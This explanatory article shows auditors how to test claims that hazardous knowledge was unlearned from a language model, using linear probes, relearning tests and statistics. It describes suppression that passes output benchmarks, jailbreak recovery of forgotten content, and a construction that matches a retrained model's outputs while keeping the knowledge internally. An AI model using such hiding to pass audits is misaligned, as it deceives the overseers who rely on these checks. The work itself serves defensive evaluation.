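# Linear probes as a test of whether a hazardous capability was really removed from an AI model

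## What a claim of capability removal asserts

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. Training the probe does not change the network. Developers sometimes announce that a large language model no longer has a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and using a probe to check this takes little compute. How much the check settles depends on what the developer has claimed, since "we removed it" can describe a model that merely declines to answer as well as one that was never trained on the material.

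### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector, a row of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens deep. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector and neither overwrites it. For any one token, layer $l$ computes

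$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the attention step's addition and $m_l$ the feed-forward step's. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

The numbers in $h$ are activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The model computes them using its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Knowledge of a subject is stored in the weights, appears in the activations when a prompt touches on the subject, and reaches the user only if the later layers pass it on. Training can stop the later layers from doing so, and the model then answers badly although its middle layers still compute the right answer. This is suppression, in which the capability is absent from the outputs but still held in the weights or activations. Capability removal is the stronger claim that the model no longer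 holds the capability. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call it an unresolved question whether current methods suppress capabilities or remove them.

### How developers try to remove a capability

The direct route is to train the model again from scratch without the unwanted material. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, judge this generally infeasible for large models because of the scale of the training data, and add that outside auditors cannot get at proprietary data in any case. Most developers therefore turn to unlearning, meaning further training or editing intended to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge. They work with a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning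 for Large Language Models*, write the goal of most such methods as a low value of

$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

where $L_f$ is a loss that rewards forgetting, $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for straying far from the original weights, and the three multipliers set the balance. The methods differ mainly in $L_f$.

Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each step makes the forget-set text less likely. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization) pushes the probability of the forgotten answers below what a frozen copy of the original model gives them, and pushes less as the gap widens. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations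 close to a fixed random vector at a chosen layer, while retain-set text produces nearly the same activations as before. Leaving material out of training keeps it from ever shaping the weights.

None of the four unlearning methods carries a general guarantee of removal. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihoods, and activation-scrambling methods as obfuscation. Neither kind is guaranteed to produce a model that matches one trained without the data. Shankar and colleagues argue that gradient ascent starts a new path instead of reversing the original training, and that this path leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

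The usual test for hazardous subjects is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A developer who reports success typically shows a WMDP score falling toward that level while scores on general knowledge hold steady. Yoon and colleagues point out that WMDP is not tied to a defined set of training data and has no retrained model for comparison. In their view, a low score shows that the knowledge has been suppressed, but not whether it has been removed.

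### What Moonshot said about Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards) but kept general coding material. ChinaTechNews reported the statement in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), along with Moonshot's explanation that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

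Moonshot backed the statement with scores on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%. DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the 90.5% and 81% figures count a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts.

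The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because it isolates the effect of the data cuts from everything else that changed since K3. Few developers publish such a comparison. The effect is small: the new training raised K3's score by about 57 points without the cuts and about 48 with them, so the cuts removed a sixth of the gain. The real effect may be even smaller. All four published scores equal a whole number out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), which suggests a test of 21 tasks. If so, the two versions differ by two tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce.

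On any reading, a model that solves 81% of such tasks has the capability. The scores are evidence of whether Moonshot met its aim of staying behind the frontier, but not of how easily the missing part could be restored. Filtering gives less reason than unlearning to suspect hidden knowledge, since nobody trained the model to withhold anything, but a model that is already good at programming may need very little further training to learn what the filter removed. That matters more for this model than for most, because Moonshot announced it as an open-weight model and promised the full weights by 4 November. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and, as Constantin notes, nobody can recall downloaded copies.

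### Four claims of rising strength

A developer who says that a model no longer knows cricket, to use a harmless example, could mean any of the claims in this table.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test that bears on it | Access the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expression | The model does not show the capability | Benchmark questions, rewordings, adversarial prompts | Outputs |
| No readout | A linear probe cannot read the capability from the activations | Linear probe | Activations |
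| No recovery | Nobody can bring the capability back within a stated budget | Relearning test, stitching | Weights; for stitching, the power to overwrite activations |
| Equivalence | The model behaves like one never trained on the material | The other tests, repeated on a reference model | Both models, with their weights |

A claim of no expression is the claim that the model fails cricket questions. Anyone who can send prompts can test it, which is why it dominates published work. It is also fragile. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase, another language or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's restrictions) often brought back supposedly forgotten content. Adding questions makes the test stricter, but it still examines only outputs, and there is a formal proof that outputs alone cannot show forgetting.

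A claim of no readout concerns the residual stream. To test it, an auditor collects true and false statements about cricket, records the activations that each produces, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier does no better on new statements than it would on a model with no knowledge of cricket, the result supports the claim, but only for linear classifiers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) makes a similar point about methods that erase concepts from activations, whose guarantees may hold only against a chosen class of predictors.

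A claim that a capability cannot be recovered needs to specify a budget in examples, training steps or money, because any capable model can relearn the capability with enough training. The main check is a relearning test, in which the model is briefly fine-tuned on a few examples and then asked questions whose answers the examples do not reveal. Stitching, which feeds one model's activations into the later layers of another, can test for a quicker route to recovery. The results are a matter of degree. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), which warns that suppression may leave recoverable structure in place, introduces an unlearning method called LOCUS and reports "consistently slower recovery" than with competing methods. Slower recovery means that restoring the capability takes more training, and whether this is enough protection depends on the resources of those who might try.

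Equivalence compares the model with a reference model, which is similar but never learned the forget set. The reference model's score is the score to expect when the capability is truly absent, and it is often above chance. A model with no cricket in its training data could still answer some cricket questions correctly using what it learned from baseball, dictionaries and the way people phrase wrong answers.

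Each claim in the table demands more evidence than the one above it and guards against a stronger adversary, but a model that passes one test can still fail a test higher in the table. For example, a model equivalent to its reference may answer a few cricket questions correctly and so fail a strict test of expression. A model may also pass the probe test but fail the relearning test if it stores its knowledge of cricket in a form that no linear classifier can detect at the layers the auditor chose. Auditors therefore have to report which claim they tested.

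Which of these claims matters depends on how much access users have to the model. If the model is behind a company's interface, most users can only send prompts, so a claim of no expression covers much of the risk, though less if the company also sells fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, every user has the access needed for every test in the table, except for a reference model, which an attacker does not need. Shankar and colleagues propose a similar scale with three levels: behavioral suppression, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They argue that true forgetting is the minimum meaningful defense for hazardous knowledge, and they found no method that reliably achieves it.

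### The case for judging removal against a retrained model

Two 2026 papers argue that the word "unlearning" is now used too broadly. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the single goal of matching models trained without the data to be forgotten. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ a precisely specified forget set within it. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below a stated tolerance. The definition compares distributions because random starting weights and data order make each training run produce a different model.

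Their case rests partly on how forgetting is usually scored. If every failed question counts as forgetting, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, while an honestly retrained model does worse because it would still give some partly right answers. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of accuracy well below the reference model's, since lack of knowledge alone would not lower it that far. They also argue that a request such as "forget how to make bombs" doesn't specify whether the model must forget ordinary chemistry too. That is a policy decision that facts about the training data cannot settle.

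Their strongest example concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning data that the company had no right to use, and must later make the model unlearn it. The company can easily make the model fail the original problems. But if the model remains better at mathematics in general than it would have been without the data, the data still influences it, and no test built from the original problems will detect that influence.

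The obvious objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to check a claim. Yoon and colleagues reply that this difficulty limits what a developer can show but doesn't change what the claim means. They say a developer without a retrained model should name the best available substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the material entered training or a smaller model trained both ways, or else claim something weaker. This is right about the claim's meaning, but the auditor still has a problem, because an early checkpoint differs from the audited model in general skill as well as in the knowledge at issue, and the comparison mixes the two. Yoon and colleagues concede more to the view that silence is sometimes enough, agreeing that it often is when the only aim is to control outputs.

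Another objection, harder to dismiss in a safety audit, is that a model retrained without the deleted data may still know the answer, because the remaining data contains the same facts. Yoon and colleagues accept this and say that a correctly unlearned model should then know it too. That is reasonable for a deletion request under privacy law, but for weapons knowledge it would let a developer pass by deleting one textbook and keeping another with the same content.

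Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining" from "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and is judged against a model retrained without those examples. Unlearning removes the whole behavior that the examples represent, and is judged against a model retrained without any example of that behavior. If the forget set holds only examples that the model never memorized, untraining can leave the model unchanged, whereas unlearning the behavior would require a large change. What Yoon and colleagues want to call machine unlearning is what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so "unlearning" is safest as a name for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Both papers use a retrained model as the standard, and for a hazardous capability that model must have been trained on none of the relevant material.

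Moonshot trained the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the deleted material, so the model meets the retraining standard for that material by construction, yet it still solves 81% of the tasks. Part of the explanation is that K3.1 Pro is, according to Moonshot's post on the Kimi blog, a post-trained version of K3, which could already solve a third of them. Another part is presumably that exploiting software draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition for this kind of reason. They write that some general capabilities arise from many different examples and correspond to no natural subset of the data. Equivalence is therefore a workable standard for a body of facts, such as the laws of cricket or the answers to a set of specialist questions, but a doubtful one for a broad skill.

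### False negatives and false positives

An audit tests for retained capability, so a positive result is a finding that the model retains some. A false negative is a finding of removal when the capability is still present or easy to recover. A false positive is a finding of retention when the model has no more of the capability than a reference model would.

Suppose an unlearned model answers 26% of four-option cricket questions correctly, and an auditor reports removal. If twenty training examples would bring the model back to 70% but lift a reference model only to 38%, the report is a false negative, even though the 26% is accurate and the narrow claim that the model doesn't express the capability may be true. Suppose another auditor fits a probe on a different model, finds that it classifies 62% of cricket statements correctly where guessing gives 50%, and reports retention. If a probe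 on the reference model also reaches 62%, that report is a false positive.

Measuring how often a test makes either mistake requires running it on models whose true state is known. Auditors can measure false positives on reference models and false negatives on suppressed anchors, which are models built to retain the knowledge without showing it in their outputs. Both rates also depend on the threshold for counting a capability as removed. Xu and colleagues ask auditors to set such thresholds, along with rules for handling uncertainty, before judging success. Under their scheme, a test that was not run does not count as a pass and leaves the claim unsupported.

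For an open-weight model, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because everyone who downloaded the model has the capability and the developer cannot take it back. A false positive leads the developer to delay a release or repeat work on a model that no longer had the capability.

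## How to build the probe

Suppose an auditor has to probe a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The developer says the model no longer knows cricket, and the auditor has 1,200 four-option cricket questions with an answer key. The auditor will fit probes on 20, 50, 100 and 200 labeled questions and score them on questions not used for fitting.

### Capabilities that can be labeled

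A probe is trained on items with a known right answer, so it suits knowledge that people can write as true and false statements. Facts are the easiest case. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the facts that models encode internally with the facts they output. It used only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because the answers are hard to guess and leave no room for dispute. Cricket has plenty of similar facts, such as who captained a touring side.

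The wrong options need as much care as the right ones, because a model that knows nothing about cricket can still reject an absurd answer. Gekhman and colleagues took wrong answers from the model's own attempts at each question. In an audit, these attempts should come from the model before unlearning, because afterwards it may produce nonsense. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, instead replaced the right answer with one that is true of somebody else and left the rest of the statement unchanged.

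They were so strict because a simple word count, with no language model involved, separated the two labels on 14 public safety datasets with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor can run the same word count on the cricket questions before probing the model, and rewrite the questions if it does better than guessing.

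Procedural skills, such as writing working code, are poorly suited to linear probes. Writing a program takes hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before, and no single position holds the answer. An auditor can instead label a finished program by running tests on it, and *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) fits probes to such labels. The model reads a problem and a candidate program, and the probe predicts from the activations whether the program is correct. This measures whether the model can tell a good program from a bad one. Neither a high score nor a low one shows whether the model can write code. A model may score high by recognizing working programs that it could never have written.

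The auditor also cannot fit a probe on facts and apply it to a skill. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that probes for correctness carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on dissimilar ones. For a claim like Moonshot's about exploiting software, a probe can test for some of the facts behind the skill, but to test the skill itself, the auditor has to give the model tasks that require it.

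### Predicting the letter or judging each option

With four-option questions, the auditor can fit the probe in two ways. One is to show the model the whole question and train a four-way classifier to predict the letter of the right answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the hazardous-knowledge questions described earlier, used this method on models treated with its own unlearning technique. It fitted the classifier on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The scores, reported for every layer, were only slightly better than guessing.

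Answer letters are arbitrary, so a letter probe works only if the model has both picked the right option and connected it to its letter by the token where the auditor reads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two separate stages of computation. Unlearning that disrupts only the connection to the letter would lower the probe's accuracy to 25% while leaving the knowledge of cricket intact, which is a false negative. The classifier also needs 4,096 weights for each letter, and 20 labels give it about five examples per letter.

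The alternative is to join the question to one option at a time and label each resulting statement true or false. The probe then uses a single set of weights for all options. To score a question, the auditor computes the probe's output for each of the four statements and takes the option with the highest output as the probe's answer, so guessing still gives 25%. This requires four passes through the model per question instead of one, or 4,800 short passes for the cricket set, which takes little compute. For an audit with few labels, this is the better choice.

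Taking the highest of the four also avoids two problems with simpler scores. Three quarters of the statements are false, so a probe that called everything false would be right 75% of the time. And as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out, when answers to many questions are ranked together, a probe that predicts a model's success can do well by recognizing hard questions. It cannot do this when it compares answers to the same question. *LUMOS* (2026) measures retained knowledge with a probe on one right and one wrong answer per question, but it reports only the average score of the right answers, which a probe could raise by rating every answer highly.

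The probe's labels should come from the answer key, not from the model's own choices. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) fitted one probe to the true answer and another to the option the model chose. The probe for the model's choice was more accurate, often above 90%, and the two signals diverged. An auditor who used the model's choices as labels would get a high probe score even if the model answered at random.

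The probe should also read activations rather than outputs. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) fitted its four-way probe to the model's output scores, which already reflect any suppression in the later layers.

### Which token and which layers

The probe usually takes the vector at the last token as its input. Only that vector can reflect the whole statement, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. All the statements should end with the same token, such as a full stop, so that the vectors differ only because of the text before it.

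Averaging over all tokens is the main alternative, and the evidence on it is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tried several designs on true and false statements and chose averaging. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found averages visibly worse than the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, though it compared them on only one model. Wu and Wei's results suggest that the better choice depends on the number of labels. With 100 labels, the last token beat a readout that learns how much weight to give each position. The learned readout overtook it at 1,000 labels on a 7-billion-parameter model and at about 300 on a 32-billion-parameter model. With 200 labels or fewer, the last token is the safer choice for the cricket audit.

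Wu and Wei probed every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models and found that the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way up, or roughly layers 21 to 25 in a 32-layer model. Moving from the last layer to the best one cut the probe's error (1 minus AUROC) by between 0.018 and 0.085. These models were intact, however. After RMU, any information a probe can still read may sit below the layer that RMU scrambles.

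The auditor can fix one layer in advance, fit a separate probe at each layer, or join all the layers into one long vector. Joining them gives 131,072 numbers per statement in this example, which is too many for a few hundred labels. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with one that reads every layer at every token, and on a 32-billion-parameter model the larger probe needed about 9,100 labels to match the smaller one. Fitting separate probes at all 32 layers is the most thorough choice, and takes little compute once the activations are saved. But testing 32 probes makes it more likely that one scores well by chance, and the statistics must allow for this. Twenty labels are too few to choose among 32 layers, so with that little data it is better to pick one beforehand, such as layer 22.

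Whatever the layer, the auditor should fit the probe afresh on the audited model rather than reuse one fitted on the original. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns that unlearning can change the geometry of the residual stream without removing the underlying association. A probe from the original model would then use the wrong direction, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the capability had been removed. There is some support for reuse, since the knowledge is easy to detect in the original model and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the best layer was the same before and after chat training in every model family tested.

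### Recording activations, and two silent bugs

For each statement, the auditor runs the model once and saves the residual stream at the last token in every layer. The cricket set has 4,800 statements, so with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the saved data takes up about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. This step is easy, but mistakes in it produce wrong scores without any error message.

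*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026), which calibrated several removal tests on small models with known contents, describes two such mistakes in an earlier, unpublished version of the work. The first came from padding. To process several prompts at once, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens until all have the same length. Kaleem's code put this padding on the left, and the software counted it when numbering the tokens. The model, GPT-2, adds a learned vector to each token according to its position number. If a 12-token prompt is padded to 20 tokens, its original tokens get positions 8 to 19 instead of 0 to 11, so the model receives a different input from the one the auditor intended.

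For one prompt, the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.9% when the prompt ran alone and about 2% in a padded batch. Kaleem had trained this model until it knew all the facts, yet with the bug it scored 38% on the facts marked for forgetting and 33% on the facts to keep. Both scores rose to 100% once the code numbered only the real tokens. The bug had affected every behavioral score in the earlier version, and Kaleem had to select all the unlearned models again. In an audit, this error favors the developer because a model that still knows the material appears to have lost most of it.

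Most current models would not have this bug, because they use rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested both designs in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. Changing the amount of padding altered about one in five of the labels predicted by their GPT-2 classifiers, which use absolute positions, but none of those predicted by a left-padded Qwen3 model, which uses rotary encoding. Padding on the right keeps the position numbers correct in either design, but the last column of a batch then holds padding for every prompt except the longest. The auditor therefore has to find each prompt's last real token from the attention mask, the list that marks which tokens are real.

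Kaleem's second bug was an extra start token, a special marker that some models expect at the beginning of every text. Kaleem had put one before each prompt when recording activations, but the models had never seen one there in training or in the behavioral tests. The probe scores and the behavioral scores therefore came from different inputs. Kaleem recorded all the activations again without the token, but does not report separately how much the token had changed the probe scores.

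The opposite mistake, adding the start token twice, is also easy to make. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) found that published code for an attack detector added it once through the chat template and again through the tokenizer. This shifted every later token by one position, so the code measured attention on the wrong stretches of text.

Simple checks catch all of these problems. The auditor can print the first few token numbers of a prompt, compare the activations of a dozen statements run singly and in a batch, and confirm that the original model, before unlearning, still answers the questions correctly. Small differences between single and batched runs are normal because rounding depends on batch shape. These differences can grow in the 16-bit format that many models run in. Kasa and colleagues saw a change in batch shape shift up to 57 percentage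 points of predicted probability. The auditor should use the same precision and batch shape for every model in a comparison.

### Fitting the classifier

The probe assigns each statement the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the recorded vector, $w$ is a vector of 4,096 weights and $b$ is a constant. Before fitting the probe, the auditor rescales each coordinate of $h$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the fitting statements to calculate the rescaling so that the held-out statements don't influence the probe.

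Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $n$ statements and labels $y_i$ of 1 for true and 0 for false, it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i+b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum penalizes confident mistakes, and the last term penalizes large weights, which is necessary when there are few labels. If some $w$ and $b$ separate the true statements from the false ones, multiplying both by ten makes every prediction more confident and the sum smaller, so without the penalty the weights would grow without limit.

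Ridge regression treats the labels as the numbers $+1$ and $-1$ and minimizes squared error with the same kind of penalty. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the rescaled vectors and $y$ holds the labels with their mean subtracted, the solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

The two forms are equal, but the right-hand one requires inverting a matrix with one row per statement. With 200 labeled questions of four options each, that matrix is 800 by 800 instead of 4,096 by 4,096. Ridge regression needs no iteration, which helps when the auditor fits probes on 32 layers at many penalties. Logistic regression is more common and gives probabilities, but the cricket audit doesn't need them because it only ranks the four options of each question. The constant $b$ cancels out in that ranking.

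The auditor has to use the data to choose the penalty strength $\lambda$. Wu and Wei tried eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000. The auditor can also try several values by splitting the fitting questions again, fitting a probe with each value on one part, and keeping the value that does best on the other.

A classifier more flexible than a linear probe is not worth using. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) prefers linear probes because a simple probe is less likely to learn the task itself from its labels, though it adds that a simple probe can still do so. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, AUROC changed by only 0.001 on average across 13 models, even with a million labels.

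The same worry about a probe learning the task speaks for few labels, since 20 questions can teach it very little cricket. More labels make the probe more sensitive. Wu and Wei found that error falls from 0.5, which is guessing, toward a floor set by the model, and that a last-token probe with $D$ labels covers a share of that distance equal to

$$\frac{D^{g}}{D^{g}+D_0^{g}}$$

For judging true and false statements with Qwen2.5 models, $g$ is 0.61. $D_0$, the number of labels that covers half the distance, is 99 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The table applies these values to the cricket audit. The lower figure comes from counting each question as one label, and the higher from counting each of its four statements separately. The true figure should lie between them, because the four statements share most of their words.

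| Labeled questions | Statements | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 27% to 47% |
| 50 | 200 | 40% to 61% |
| 100 | 400 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 800 | 61% to 78% |

These are rough figures from an intact model of another family, and Wu and Wei measured nothing below 32 labels. Still, the figures show that a failed probe with 20 labels is weak evidence of removal. The auditor should report results for all four sizes but name the 200-label fit as the main result before seeing any scores. The smaller fits depend heavily on which questions they include, so the auditor should repeat each with perhaps 20 random draws and average the scores.

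### Why accuracy on the fitting questions means nothing

A probe fitted on 200 cricket questions will usually classify all 800 of their statements correctly, and would do so even if the labels came from coin flips. The reason is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take $p$ points in $n$ dimensions, with no unlucky alignments among them, and label each one true or false. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates the result, the number of labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce is

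$$C(p,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

out of $2^p$ labelings in all. A probe's constant $b$ frees the boundary from the origin and acts as one extra dimension. For three points on a sheet of paper, $n$ is therefore 3 and the formula gives 8, which is every possible labeling. For four points it gives 14 of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labelings that put opposite corners together.

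*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that, in general, a linear boundary can reproduce every labeling of a set of points if there are no more points than dimensions, and half of all labelings if there are twice as many points as dimensions. For the cricket model, the number of dimensions $n$ is 4,097, so a probe can fit any labeling of 800 statements. Labeling the whole set of 4,800 would hardly help, because a probe can fit nearly all labelings of that many points. A strong penalty may prevent a perfect fit, but the probe's accuracy on the questions used to fit it is still not evidence of whether the model knows about cricket.

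The auditor measures the probe's accuracy only on held-out questions, which must differ from the fitting questions in content as well as wording. Suppose the fitting set asks who captained England on the 1932–33 tour of Australia, and the held-out set asks who led England in the Bodyline series. Both questions are about the same tour and have the same answer, Douglas Jardine. A probe that has learned to give high scores to statements ending in "Jardine" will get the second question right even if the model no longer contains that knowledge. To prevent this, the auditor puts all four statements from a question, all rewordings of it, and all questions about the same person or match on the same side of the split.

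Published studies group items by whatever unit they share when splitting the data. Kaleem used several prompts about each of a set of invented people and split the data into four folds by person, keeping all prompts about one person together. Kaleem held out each fold in turn, repeated this for three different splits, and chose the penalty using a further grouped split within the fitting folds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took many activations from each chain of reasoning and split by question, because activations from one chain are strongly correlated. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) grouped by passage. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which looks for traces of memorized text, tests each probe on a memorized sequence left out of its fitting data.

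Folds are useful when there are few questions, because every question gets a held-out score. With 1,200 questions, a single split is simpler. The cricket auditor draws the fitting sets from a pool of 400 questions and keeps the other 800 for scoring.

### How many held-out questions

The number of labels determines how good the probe is, and the number of held-out questions determines how precisely the auditor can measure it. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a true accuracy of 33% where guessing gives 25%. This is a small effect, equal to knowing about one answer in nine and guessing the rest. Let the test have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is there. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

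$$m = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.433 + 0.842\times 0.470}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 192$$

where $p_0$ is 0.25, $p_1$ is 0.33, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. So the auditor needs about 190 held-out questions, or a dozen more with an exact binomial test. With 192, any score above about 30% counts as better than guessing.

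That holds for one probe at one layer. An auditor who fits all 32 layers and reports the best result has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance would be 81% if the layers were independent. Neighboring layers are very similar, so the true figure is lower, but how much lower can't be known in advance. The safe correction is to divide the 5% by 32 and test each layer at 0.16%. This raises 1.645 in the formula to 2.955, and the number of questions needed to about 440. With only 192 questions, the corrected test would detect a true 33% at a given layer just 36% of the time. This is a serious problem in a removal audit, because a capability that the test misses could be wrongly judged to have been removed.

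The auditor can avoid the correction by choosing the layer on the fitting questions, using the same inner split that sets the penalty, and then testing that layer once on the held-out set. About 190 held-out questions are then enough, but if the layer is chosen poorly, the probe can miss knowledge it would have found at another layer. The 800 held-out cricket questions are enough to test every layer with the correction. At each layer, a probe passes if its accuracy is at least 29.5%, and a probe with a true accuracy of 33% passes about 98% of the time.

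These counts assume that the questions are independent. If the set has three wordings of every fact, and the probe's results on wordings of the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, then 800 questions carry only as much information as 400 independent ones, which is fewer than the full search needs. The tests also assume that a model with no knowledge scores 25%, which the auditor has to check with shuffled labels and a reference model.

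A score below the mark is not yet evidence of removal, because the probe's true accuracy could be higher. If the main probe, at a layer fixed beforehand, gets 26% of the 800 questions right, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is below 29%. With 100 held-out questions and the same score, its true accuracy could be as high as 33% at that confidence level.

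## What a high probe score proves

Developers may be reluctant to give an auditor access to a model's activations, so the auditor should be able to explain why outputs are not enough. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any score computed from outputs, some model gets exactly the same score as a properly retrained model while retaining all of the original model's knowledge.

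### Why no output score is enough

The proof constructs such a model. Let $f$ be the original model, which knows cricket, and let $h_f(x)$ be its last hidden vector for an input $x$. Let $g$ be a model that never learned cricket, with output scores $g(x) = V h_g(x) + b$. Now run both networks side by side, join their hidden vectors into one longer vector, and give the part that comes from $f$ a weight of zero:

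$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix} + b = V h_g(x) + b = g(x)$$

The combined model $\tilde g$ gives the same output as $g$ for every input, so any quantity computed from outputs is the same for both. These quantities include accuracy on cricket questions, the success rate of an attacker who can only query the model, and any statistical distance from a retrained model's outputs. But if the probe $w \cdot h_f + c$ detects cricket in the original model $f$, then a probe on $\tilde g$ with weights of zero on $h_g$, weights $w$ on $h_f$, and the same constant $c$ gives identical results. The best linear probe on $\tilde g$ is therefore at least as good as the best one on $f$, although a probe fitted on few labels may do slightly worse because it has more weights to fit.

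Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one of these models from a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and chose the digit 3 as the material to forget. The model's outputs matched those of a network retrained without 3s. A linear probe for whether an image showed a 3 explained 86% of the variance in the labels, compared with 84% in the original network.

The result covers only tests that don't change the model's weights. A relearning test also reads the model's outputs, but it trains the model first, and the zero weights on $h_f$ can become nonzero during that training. The proof also assumes that the auditor doesn't know the hidden features. If the model were a linear read-out on $d$ known features, its outputs on $d$ suitable inputs would reveal all its weights.

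Nobody is likely to release two networks joined together, but much simpler edits have the same effect. Deleting a classifier's output unit for one class brings accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Ordinary unlearning can have nearly the same result. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran seven unlearning methods on an image classifier but let each one change only the last layer. When the task was to forget one class out of ten, all seven methods brought accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other nine within a percentage point of the original model's 94%. The hidden layers still held all the information they had held before.

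### Probes that learn from their labels

A probe can score well on cricket questions because it learned some cricket from the labels it was trained on. The auditor would then wrongly attribute that knowledge to the model.

The easiest check is to randomize the labels. The auditor marks one of the four options in each question as correct at random, then repeats the whole procedure, from choosing the penalty to scoring the held-out questions. The scores should average 25%. A higher average suggests a mistake, such as the same questions appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

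A thousand shuffles also give a better correction for searching many layers. In each shuffle, the auditor records the best score among the 32 layers, and the real best score has to beat 95% of these shuffled scores. This threshold is usually lower than the one from dividing the 5% by 32, because the shuffles reflect how similar neighboring layers are. The repeats take little compute with ridge regression, since the matrix to invert does not depend on the labels.

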